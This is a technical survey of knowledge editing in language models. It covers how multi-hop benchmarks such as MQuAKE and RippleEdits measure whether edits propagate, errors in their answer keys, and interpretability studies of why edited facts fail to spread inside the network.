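If editing a model's weights automatically updated the beliefs that follow from the edit, developers would not have to choose between coherent weights and coherent answers. Peter Hase, Mona Diab and colleagues made an early attempt to measure whether this happens in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). They tested the edited statement, its paraphrases and statements that the edit entails. For example, a model that learns that vipers are vertebrates should also conclude that vipers have brains. They also proposed SLAG (sequential, local and generalizing updates), an objective for training learned optimizers, which are networks that learn how to update a model's beliefs.

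Most later evidence comes from two benchmarks published in 2023, MQuAKE and RippleEdits. On both, editing a model's weights to change one fact often failed to change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. But MQuAKE's answer key contained many errors, and on both benchmarks the same edited model can score very differently depending on what counts as a success.

### Questions made from chains of facts

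Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from Wikidata and proposed a method, MeLLo, for answering its questions. To build the dataset, they started with 37 common relations and the most common fifth of entities. Each case is a chain of two to four facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each chain into three differently worded questions, which should mention the starting entity and the relations but not the entities in between.

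One case asks who created the official language of the city where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked. The benchmark lists Finnish as the official language of Helsinki, where Vanhanen worked, and Mikael Agricola as the creator of Finnish. An edit changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech, so the answer should change to J. R. R. Tolkien.

Edits like this make up the counterfactual set, MQuAKE-CF, which has 9,218 cases with one to four edits each. Most researchers use a sample of 3,000 cases. The temporal set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases with one real change each, and three quarters of its questions have only two steps. Before asking the questions, evaluators install the edits either for a single case or for many cases together, up to the whole set.

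Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall one at a time, so a lack of knowledge about the original facts cannot explain its failures. These are GPT-J's scores on MQuAKE-CF, in percent, with each case edited separately:

| Editor | New facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 43.4 | 42.1 |
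| MEND | 72.8 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| ROME | 90.8 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 8.1 | 12.3 |

MEMIT installed nearly every edit, but the edited model could seldom use the new facts to answer multi-hop questions. The fair baseline for its accuracy on these questions is the unedited model's 43.4%.

A multi-hop question can use an edited fact in its first step or a later one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests these positions separately, with 240 two-hop questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second. This distinction is relevant to the internal causes of failure.

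### Six kinds of ripple effect

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, which tests a wider range of consequences. They illustrate its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
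| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The first of the two compositionality tests adds a fact about the new object, Carminowe. The second starts from another subject, the record label, and adds a fact that links it to Prince.

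The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits about random entities and 1,000 false edits about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. Edits have 19 to 27 test questions on average.

MEND, ROME and MEMIT had average accuracies of 38% to 66% on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Including aliasing raises these averages, because every method scored at least 86.8% on it. On popular entities, GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT averaged 49.6%. It scored 100% on both aliasing and preservation, but averaged 24% on the other four criteria, including 6.7% on logical generalization.

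The subject's popularity also made a large difference. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random entities but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them. Another possibility is that the model had seen the old facts about them more often.

In-context editing, in which the prompt began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact, did best overall. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers could not edit, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three subsets, but it scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular entities, partly because it often declined to answer.

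### Most failures were not the old answer

A stored view that a database has failed to update still shows the old row, so one might expect a badly edited model to keep giving the old answer. Cohen and colleagues checked this by labelling 200 failures for each combination of method and model:

| Model and method | Old answer | Withheld answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
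| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2, in context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, in context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every row, at least 68% of the failures were not the old answer. The edit usually changed the derived fact without making it correct. An engineer who checked an edited model only for outdated answers would therefore miss most of the failures.

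Refusing to guess is arguably better than giving a wrong answer, but the benchmark gives no credit for either. This matters most for in-context editing, which produced fewer wrong answers and more refusals than ROME on the two larger models.

### The best recent scores

These results are old by the standards of the field. On MQuAKE, the highest recent scores belong to systems that keep edits outside the weights. Chan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperPatch*, store facts in a hypergraph, where a single link can join all the people, places and other details involved in an event. The system splits a question into steps and, for each one, retrieves facts by the similarity of their wording and by their position in the graph. Chan and colleagues tested it on a corrected version of the 3,000-case sample. Here are the results with Qwen3 8B, in percent:

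| Method | Final answer, 1 case | Every step, 1 case | Final answer, all cases | Every step, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 34.7 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| MEMIT | 29.2 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| MeLLo | 51.9 | 35.5 | 43.3 | 36.0 |
| PokeMQA | 51.4 | 42.9 | 41.7 | 36.4 |
| HyperPatch | 94.7 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 71.4 |

The weight editors did poorly even though Chan and colleagues gave them the correct breakdown of each question. A newer model alone has evidently not solved the problem for ROME and MEMIT.

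Part of HyperPatch's advantage seems to come from storing each event whole instead of splitting it into triples. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and all the edits in the store, replacing the hypergraph with ordinary triples lowered the share of fully correct chains from 69.6% to 39.7%. *EVEDIT* also replaced triples with events, but it did so to make the meaning of an edit clearer, while in HyperPatch the events helped the system find the right facts.

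HyperPatch did even better on the real changes in MQuAKE-T, with 96.8% of final answers correct when the store held all the edits. But this set has become too easy for newer models. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered 60.8% of the two-hop questions correctly before any editing, probably because its training data already included the changes. MEMIT scored 55.2% on the whole set with Qwen3 8B. The models and the mix of questions differ, but MEMIT's score may reflect the model's original training more than the edits.

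The strongest recent results for weight editing on RippleEdits come from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Their editor, JNO, uses logical rules to generate related facts that should change and collects others that should stay the same. It then plans all the changes together and rejects an edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 839 edits about popular entities, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 53.8% and 36.1% for ROME.

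But JNO itself writes some of an edit's consequences into the weights, as *ChainEdit* does, and Huang and colleagues gave the same related facts to the other editors. The scores therefore measure how well an editor can install a group of connected facts, not how far a single edit spreads on its own.

Huang and colleagues also measured both spread and damage. Across five weight editors on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. In the same tests, 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. A benchmark that measured only derived facts would miss this damage. Greater spread doesn't have to bring more damage, though, since GLAME, the editor with the most successful spread, also did the least damage.

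### Right answers from wrong chains

In the HyperPatch results, methods that edit a model's weights show the largest gap between final-answer accuracy and hop-wise accuracy. Hop-wise accuracy, the stricter measure that Gu and colleagues introduced with PokeMQA, requires the intermediate answers a model writes down to match the expected chain exactly.

A wrong chain can easily reach the correct final answer when the last relation has few possible values, as with continents. When MEMIT was applied to one case at a time, about four in five correct final answers came without a fully correct chain. For HyperPatch, the share was between one in five and one in four.

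Hop-wise accuracy scored by exact match counts a valid route to the answer as an error if the benchmark doesn't list that route. The measure also requires a system that writes out its steps, so it can't score a model that answers directly from its weights. Even when the written steps are correct, the model may not have computed its answer that way.

### Answers that other edits had changed

Batched editing exposed a more basic fault in MQuAKE. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that edits from other cases had made the expected answers wrong in 998 of the 3,000 sampled cases. For example, one case asks who created the official language of the city where the game developer Housemarque has its headquarters. The city is Helsinki, as in the question about Vanhanen, and this case's edit credits William Shakespeare with creating Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare. But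 once both cases' edits are in the store, Helsinki's official language is Black Speech and the right answer is Tolkien. A system that applied every edit correctly would therefore be marked wrong.

The benchmark derived each expected answer from one case's edits, then combined the edits of all the cases without rederiving the answers, which in database terms is a failure of view maintenance.

Wang and colleagues removed the 998 broken cases. With all edits in the store, GPT-3.5's score then rose from 38.0% to 53.7% with their method, but only from 20.0% to 25.1% with MeLLo. Some of the increase may come from easier questions, because the remaining chains average 2.7 facts instead of 3.0. But the broken cases had also hidden much of the difference between the two methods.

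A fuller audit followed from a different team, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. They found these faults in the original 3,000-case sample:

| Fault | Cases affected |
|---|---|
| Another case's edit changes the answer to an edited case | 14 with 100 cases edited, 998 with all edited |
| An edit changes the answer to a case that should be unedited | 2,013 with 100 cases edited, none with all edited |
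| All three versions of the question omit part of the chain | 672 |
| Edits contradict each other directly | 3 |
| The case duplicates another | 4 |

The direct contradictions concern the Ford Mustang, which different edits assign to Nintendo and to Fiat. In one case with missing information, the chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three questions ask only for Mohler's own religion. No editing method could reliably infer the missing step.

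The audit's headline figure, that errors corrupt up to 76% of MQuAKE, refers to MQuAKE-T when 100 cases are edited and the rest are supposed to keep their old answers. The original experiments, and most later ones, asked questions only about edited cases, so this fault did not affect their scores. But those experiments also could not show whether a method had damaged answers that should have stayed the same.

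To repair the benchmark, Zhong, Lu and colleagues rewrote the questions and corrected the contradictions. For each question, they also hid any edits made for other cases that would change its answer. This works for edits kept in an external store but not for edits already in the weights, so the researchers made a separate set of 6,334 cases for methods that edit weights.

They then retested several methods, including their own, GWalk, which stores edits as triples and looks them up by subject and relation. The scores below are for Vicuna 7B with 1,000 counterfactual cases edited, or with all the temporal cases edited:

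| Method | Original sample | Corrected by MQuAKE's builders | Remastered | MQuAKE-T, original | MQuAKE-T, remastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 30.8 | 44.4 |
| GWalk | 36.1 | 41.0 | 57.4 | 46.4 | 54.9 |

On the counterfactual questions, the repairs barely changed MeLLo's score but raised GWalk's by 21 points. Errors in the expected answers have little effect on a weak method's score because it fails most questions anyway, but a strong method loses points whenever its correct answer differs from an incorrect expected one.

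The audit also raises the possibility that some methods learned features of the benchmark. PokeMQA trained its classifiers on MQuAKE cases outside the 3,000-case sample, and those cases use the same 37 relations as the sample. On the 6,334-case set with every case edited, it correctly answered 30.8% of edited questions from the training portion but only 3.3% from the test portion. GWalk, which has no such training, had a much smaller gap, with 62.1% on the training portion and 44.6% on the test portion.

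The version corrected by MQuAKE's own builders, which Chan and colleagues used, still has 633 cases with missing information. If none of them could be answered from their wording, a perfect system would score 78.9%. HyperPatch scored 94.7% when the store held only the edits for one case. Some of the missing information may be easy to guess, but a small store also gives clues, since nearly every edit in it belongs to the question being asked. With all the edits in the store, the score fell to 76.2%, just below the 78.9% limit. The score with the full store is therefore probably the better guide to how well the system works.

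### Counting only successful edits

Cohen and colleagues evaluated an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly. They also dropped test questions that the model had answered wrongly before the edit. This separates a failure to spread from a failure to install the edit, but the scores cover only installed edits. A method that installs half its edits and gets 60% of their consequences right scores 60%, although it would get only 30% right across all the requested edits.

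The filters can also cause different methods to be tested on different questions. For recent facts, the evaluation kept 29% of the test questions for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3. Cohen and colleagues gave no in-context results for GPT-2 and GPT-J because at most a fifth of the edits in each subset were testable. The scores that favour in-context editing therefore exclude the models on which few of its edits could be tested.

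Huang and colleagues instead counted every requested edit, including those that JNO refused. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with those from 2023 to measure progress, even though both are labeled RippleEdits. The 2026 benchmark built from mined logical rules has a different problem, since a model could answer some of its questions correctly even when the edit had failed.

A filter also depends on an accurate test of whether the edit worked. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Edits worked well when the new object was a single token but failed more often for longer objects. About 98% of CounterFact objects are single tokens for one of these models, so the standard test had missed the problem. Including partly filled answers when computing the edit restored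 much of the lost performance.

### Do these tests include view updates?

MQuAKE's questions follow a chain of facts forward. An edit changes one link, and the model has to give the new answer at the end of the chain. This is view maintenance, with the links as base facts and the final answer as a derived one. The compositionality tests in RippleEdits have the same form. If an edit changed Ana's employer, they would test the model's answer about her city.

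One MQuAKE case combines two kinds of edit. It moves the place of George Orwell's death to Bucharest, and it puts Bucharest in North America. The second edit changes a derived fact, because a city's continent normally follows from its country. For the edit to hold, either Bucharest is no longer in Romania or Romania is no longer in Europe. The case can be scored without settling which, because it asks only on which continent the author of *1984* died, and the answer is the same either way. The answer to a question about Bucharest's country would depend on which of the two facts had changed.

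In some cases, the RippleEdits tests do favor one translation, apparently unintentionally. Siblings normally share a mother, so the edit that makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince could assign Prince's mother to Carminowe or Carminowe's mother to Prince. According to the paper's description of relation specificity, Prince's mother should not change. But its rule for generating logical generalization questions assigns the new sibling's mother to the subject, which would give Prince a new mother. The paper thus treats two different translations of the same view update as correct.

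The two benchmarks therefore mainly test view maintenance, but they also include some view updates. Some edits change derived facts, and the scoring either doesn't test for the difference between possible outcomes or arbitrarily accepts one of them. Logical generalization questions, where conflicts like the one about Prince's mother are most likely, make up only about 10% to 20% of the questions in each subset of RippleEdits.

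Other studies come closer. *EVEDIT* used statements with several possible explanations, such as two distant cities being near each other, but it measured the model's certainty, not whether its answers were consistent. The Bayesian test by Hase, Hofweber and colleagues calculates how much each belief should change, but like multi-hop tests, it edits an upstream fact and checks a downstream one.

### A test item for view-update ambiguity

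A test of view updates would have to edit a derived fact that has at least two possible explanations, and then ask about the base facts as well. Ana's case can serve as a sample item. Before the edit, the evaluator confirms that the model places Ana and Bruno at Norte Lab, Norte Lab in Porto and Sud Lab in Lyon. The edit is (Ana, works in, Lyon), and four questions follow:

| Outcome | Ana's city | Ana's employer | Norte Lab's city | Bruno's city |
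|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana changed jobs | Lyon | Sud Lab | Porto | Porto |
| Norte Lab moved | Lyon | Norte Lab | Lyon | Lyon |
| Incoherent | Lyon | Norte Lab | Porto | Porto |

The item needs three versions, each starting from a fresh copy of the model. The first adds the triple (Norte Lab, is in, Porto) to the edit, so the only correct outcome is that Ana changed jobs. The second adds (Ana, works at, Norte Lab), which makes the lab's relocation the correct outcome. The third adds nothing and leaves the cause open. Because the additions are ordinary triples, weight editors that accept a batch can process them, and in-context systems can put them in the prompt.

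In the two versions with an added triple, the model should get a point only if all four answers match the correct row. If the evaluator scored each answer separately, the incoherent model would get three out of four when Ana has changed jobs. The model should also have to pass both versions, because an editor that always changes the employer and never the address would pass one of them without using the added fact. The evaluator can accept another laboratory as Ana's employer if the model also places that laboratory in Lyon.

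The open version needs a different score. Suppose a model reasonably gives a 40% chance that Norte Lab moved, a 35% chance that Ana joined Sud Lab and a 25% chance that she joined another laboratory in Lyon. Her most likely employer is still Norte Lab, at 40%, and Norte Lab's most likely location is still Porto, at 60%. An evaluator who looks only at the top answers would put this model in the incoherent row, although its credences are consistent.

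The evaluator should therefore compare probabilities. If Ana certainly works in Lyon, she can't work at Norte Lab while Norte Lab is in Porto. A coherent model must satisfy

$$P(\text{Ana works at Norte Lab}) + P(\text{Norte Lab is in Porto}) \le 1.$$

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If a model had added "Lyon" without revising its old beliefs, the sum would be close to 2. The evaluator can run this check without deciding what happened to Ana or how likely people are to change jobs.

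## Why edits often fail to spread inside the network

Multi-hop tests show that edited models often get the consequences of an edit wrong, but not why. The model may hold Ana's city as a separate fact, like a row in a stored view that nobody has refreshed. Or it may compute the city from her employer, like a view that runs on request, and make an error in doing so. To distinguish these cases, researchers read and alter a model's hidden states while it answers.

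### How a model answers a two-hop question

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. The prompt never names Lennon, the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how models complete such prompts without writing out the intermediate step. They built 82,020 prompts from Wikidata and, for each model, removed those it could complete with part of the prompt missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out which entity a hidden state represented, they copied the state into a second prompt that led the model to name and describe the entity.

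When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, this method found the bridge entity (here, Lennon) at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 49% of cases, and it first appeared at about layer 8 of 40 on average. The method found the final answer at the end of the whole prompt in 71% of cases, first at about layer 17. This order suggests that early layers identify Lennon, middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, and later layers retrieve his spouse.

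Each layer runs only once per token, so a model that identifies Lennon too late may already have passed the layers that could supply his spouse's name. Biran and colleagues tested this on prompts where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. This corrected up to 66% of the failures, an upper limit because a prompt counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked.

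Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, replaced the bridge entity inside the model. For the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located ...", they swapped the model's representation of France for one of China, which should change the answer to "renminbi". Swaps like this had the expected effect in 85% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 97% for Qwen2.5 7B. If the models had stored the currency used at the Eiffel Tower as a separate fact, replacing France should not have changed the answer, so the result suggests that the answer is a view computed on request.

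But models don't always compute the answer this way. The filter for incomplete prompts removed 10% to 14% of the 82,020 prompts, depending on the model. The models couldn't complete many of the remaining prompts, so shortcuts may account for more than 10% to 14% of correct answers.

### One fact in two places

Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) that GPT-J retrieves the same fact in different layers depending on whether the prompt names the fact's subject. If a prompt asks for the capital of Spain, early MLPs retrieve "Madrid" at the token "Spain". If it asks for the capital of "the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship", the model has to identify the country first. At the end of such prompts, information about the unnamed country peaked in layers 15 to 17 and information about the answer in layers 21 to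 24. Suppressing the country in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21 reduced support for the answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had a negligible effect.

An edit to the early layers can therefore miss the second lookup. After an edit that made Hartford the capital of Spain, the model answered "Hartford" when asked directly but "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Picasso's country. PMET, a weight editor in the same family as MEMIT, answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first, but only 2.9% when it came second.

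This resembles a base fact that a database keeps in two tables, only one of which was updated. The model still computes its answer, but from the outdated copy, so this doesn't look like either a stored view or a computed one.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a similar division in GPT-2 Large. On average across 100 two-hop questions, MLPs in two separate groups of layers, 0 to 10 and 17 to 22, contributed strongly to the answer. The paper tentatively links the later group to combining the facts. Yao and colleagues describe the opposite failure in WISE, an editor that changes later layers. If a question needs the new fact in its first hop, the earlier layers retrieve the old one before the edit can take effect.

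*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* measured both failures by making ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions answered correctly, and specificity on a separate set of 100 CounterFact edits:

| Edited layers | Edited fact used first | Edited fact used second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
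| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

As the two-step account predicts, early edits worked better for the first hop and late edits for the second. But depth isn't the only problem, since even the layer 20 edits succeeded on just 10.0% of second-hop questions. Late edits were also more sensitive to wording. When a direct question about one of these facts was reworded, the model gave the new object 79.7% of the time after an edit at layer 5 and 28.1% of the time after one at layer 20. ROME's key vector varies more with the wording in later layers. The cosine similarity between the keys for two wordings (1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

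Writing the fact into six layers raised the average of the two columns from 16.1% to 31.6%, entirely because of the second hop, but specificity collapsed and the model's text became repetitive. The model also tended to stop at the intermediate answer. If an edit made the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a question about the tallest building's country might get the answer "Eiffel Tower". With six edited layers, intermediate answers like this replaced 55.8% of the final answers that the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 29.8% when only layer 5 was edited and 3.2% before editing.

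The number of places an editor must reach also depends on the type of model. In an ordinary language model, a subject at the start of a prompt can't receive information from the words after it. Diffusion language models lack this restriction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found that their first attention layer already mixes the wording of the relation into the subject, so the key depends on that wording and on whether the question is forward or reverse. An editor that covered several masked versions of a statement, in both directions, raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2%. Published editors for ordinary models had gained less than three points on such questions.

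### Training the whole route

IFMET, a method from Zhang, Li and colleagues, edits each fact twice. It first edits early layers using a direct prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is", then later layers using a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On questions that used the edited fact in the last step, GPT-J's accuracy was 33.4% with IFMET, compared with 6.5% with PMET, and the share of old answers was 24.3%, compared with 41.9%.

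Most of the gain from the second edit required both the two-hop prompt and the later layers. On a smaller test set, IFMET scored 28.4% and PMET 15.9%. Using a direct prompt for the later layers gave 17.7%, and using the two-hop prompt on early layers gave 15.1%. However, the two-hop prompts used the benchmark's own facts, so some may have resembled the test questions.

CaKE instead trains low-rank adapters in every layer on tasks that require the new fact. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one task, three people wear different colours and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it has to retrieve the new fact in its later layers. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page mentions this person's country, so it has to retrieve the fact in its earlier layers and then use it. The colours and page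 numbers are invented so that the tasks don't reveal answers to the test.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on the 3,000-case MQuAKE sample, using their own implementation of IFMET. These are the percentages of multi-hop questions answered correctly:

| Method | What it changes | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Early layers | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| ROME | One early layer | 17.6 | 10.7 |
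| WISE | Later layers | 24.0 | 9.8 |
| IFMET | Early and later layers | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on the fact | All layers | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| CaKE | All layers, with practice tasks | 57.3 | 61.4 |

CaKE outperforms ordinary fine-tuning, but a later analysis of its errors makes it less likely that this is because practice teaches a model to reason with a new fact.

### The second hop still gets the old entity

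Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated two kinds of question that MQuAKE combines into a single score. In the first kind, the edited fact comes last, so the right answer is the object the model has just learned to output. Models edited by ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of these questions correctly, and these questions made up 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5. In the second kind, the model must combine the new object with a fact it already knew, as when an edit gives Ana a new employer and the question asks for the employer's city. On 213 such questions, fine-tuning scored about 30% and CaKE 27% to 34%, depending on the model. With their original facts, the same models scored 51% to 54%.

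Fine-tuning thus has the opposite weakness to ROME, which did better when the edited fact came first. To find the cause, Shi examined the hidden state at the phrase that describes the bridge, which in Ana's case would be "Ana's employer". In Qwen2.5, the second hop uses this state up to about layer 24 of 28. Before an edit, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions. This rose to 38% after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE. The models had learned to output the new name, but in most questions the second hop still used a state closer to the old entity.

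Shi tested whether this caused the failures by replacing only that hidden state with the one the original model has after reading the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the second step was largely intact but had been getting the wrong input. This is strong evidence for a view computed on request, and also evidence against the idea that these models mainly need practice at reasoning.

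Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, makes this correction during training. It adds a term to the loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d(s))-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2},$$

where $h_t(d(s))$ is the hidden state at layer $t$ after a description such as "Ana's employer", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state after reading "Sud Lab". A second term keeps the same descriptions of other people, such as "Bruno's employer", where they were. LEGIBLE answered 71% of the bridge questions correctly on Qwen2.5, more than the 54% the model managed with its original facts. It also kept 66% of correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 42% for plain fine-tuning. Putting the old entity back into models trained this way lowered accuracy again, from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%.

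However, all these questions spell out both steps. "Which city is Ana's employer in?" mentions an employer, which gives the model a place to compute the bridge. A model that answers this question by computing the bridge might still use a separate association to answer "Which city does Ana work in?", which doesn't mention the employer.

### Spread by similarity

Edits also change facts that don't follow from them. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that a measure called GradSim helps predict where an edit will spread. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts, so it is high when training on one fact would also tend to make the other more probable. Edits spread correctly more often where GradSim was high. It was low in three kinds of failure, involving negated statements, questions in another language, and edits that spread too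 far. These findings are correlations, and the paper doesn't establish what causes an edit to spread.

Computing gradients for thousands of facts is expensive. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a cheaper measure, CLaRE, which runs the model only as far as one intermediate layer. It compares the hidden states $h_a$ and $h_b$ at the last token of each fact's subject:

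$$\text{CLaRE}(a,b)=\cos(h_a,h_b)$$

Researchers measured how much 1,000 facts changed after edits to other facts, using five editors and three models. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.69 with GradSim, and CLaRE was 2.74 times as fast. These correlations may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs of facts to cover a wide range of the changes seen in an earlier trial. In one example, an edit to a political fact changed the model's answer about music.

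CLaRE predicts how much an edit will change another answer, but not whether that answer should change. It gives the same score in both directions, but entailment can run in only one. Ana's employer and its address determine her city, but her city doesn't determine her employer. The relation may also have no effect on the score. In "Ana works at" and "Ana was born in", the hidden state at "Ana" is identical because an ordinary language model processes the name before the words that differ. The score is therefore exactly 1, although a new job doesn't change where she was born.

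A database, by contrast, updates rows by dependency rather than resemblance. When Ana changes jobs, the system recomputes the rows that depend on her employer, whatever they look like, and leaves Bruno's similar row unchanged.

### Why neighbours are hard to protect

Huang and colleagues found that edits often disturbed facts that should have stayed the same, especially when those facts' keys were close to the edited one or when many of them were crowded together. Facts that should change were updated most successfully when their keys were moderately close to the edited one. Very close keys could make the results worse if the facts needed different new values. These findings are also correlations, since the researchers did not vary the distances experimentally.

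Simple algebra shows why closeness causes trouble. Suppose the edited matrix $W'$ has to turn key $k_1$ into value $v_1$ and key $k_2$ into value $v_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $W'(k_1-k_2)=v_1-v_2$, and therefore

$$\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert\le\lVert W'\rVert\,\lVert k_1-k_2\rVert.$$

Nearly identical keys can produce very different values only if $W'$ is large, and a large matrix can also amplify other inputs. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole group of facts.

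They derive a similar limit for a fact that must not change at all. If its key has cosine similarity $d$ with the edited key $k$, and $B$ is the largest update the editor allows, the edited value can move by at most $B\lVert k\rVert\sqrt{1-d^2}$. If Ana's and Bruno's keys have a similarity of 0.99, an editor that leaves Bruno's value unchanged can move Ana's at most about 14% as far as it could if the keys were perpendicular.

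The editor JNO balances these pressures with two penalties, one that protects preserved facts and one that coordinates dependent facts. On Llama 3 8B, removing the first penalty lowered relation specificity from 72.4% to 56.1%, but logical generalization only from 72.1% to 70.8%. Removing the second lowered logical generalization to 61.2% and relation specificity to 68.3%. An editor can therefore pursue the two goals partly separately, provided it can identify which facts belong in which group. JNO uses logical rules outside the network to identify them, much as a database uses a query.

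### Is the old fact gone or only hidden?

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, suspected that edited models fail multi-hop questions because they retain the old fact. They measured how strongly GPT-J still favoured the old object after a ROME edit, using the object's standardised score among all possible next tokens. When this score was higher, the model gave the old answer to multi-hop questions more often and the correct answer less often. But when a question involved several edits, they added up the scores, so a high total could partly reflect the number of edits the model had to get right.

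KELE adds a penalty to ROME that applies whenever the old object ranks among the model's top $k$ predictions. This improved multi-hop accuracy on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, but a model may still hold a fact even if the edit makes the answer less likely on one prompt.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* also found traces of old facts, with the original answer still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They used 3,000 CounterFact edits, each made separately with ROME, to train a single mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero. They then applied it to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the entries made the old object more probable than the new one again in 82% of these cases. Across three models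 and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The mask can't have supplied old facts it was never trained on, so they must have survived the edits.

The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which attention in later layers picks up. MLPs after the edited layer behave much as they do for unedited facts. When Holmov and colleagues used a mask to remove the excess attention during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these editors suppress old facts without overwriting them. The closest database counterpart is a row marked as deleted but left in the table, where a query that ignores the mark will still find it.

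They also argue that this explains why edits fail to spread, but they did not test multi-hop questions. A surviving old fact would explain old answers like "Madrid". It explains the failures on RippleEdits less well, because most of the wrong answers there were not the old answer.

### Undoing edits and making many of them

If the old fact survives, an edit should be reversible. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reverses edits without knowing what they were. It splits the edited matrix into rank-one parts, ordered by size, and drops the largest, where a rank-one edit tends to show up. This recovered original answers and largely restored the models' output probabilities. The KL divergence, a measure of difference from the original model, fell from 11.567 to 0.218 for GPT-J, but only from 8.988 to 1.534 for Qwen2.5.

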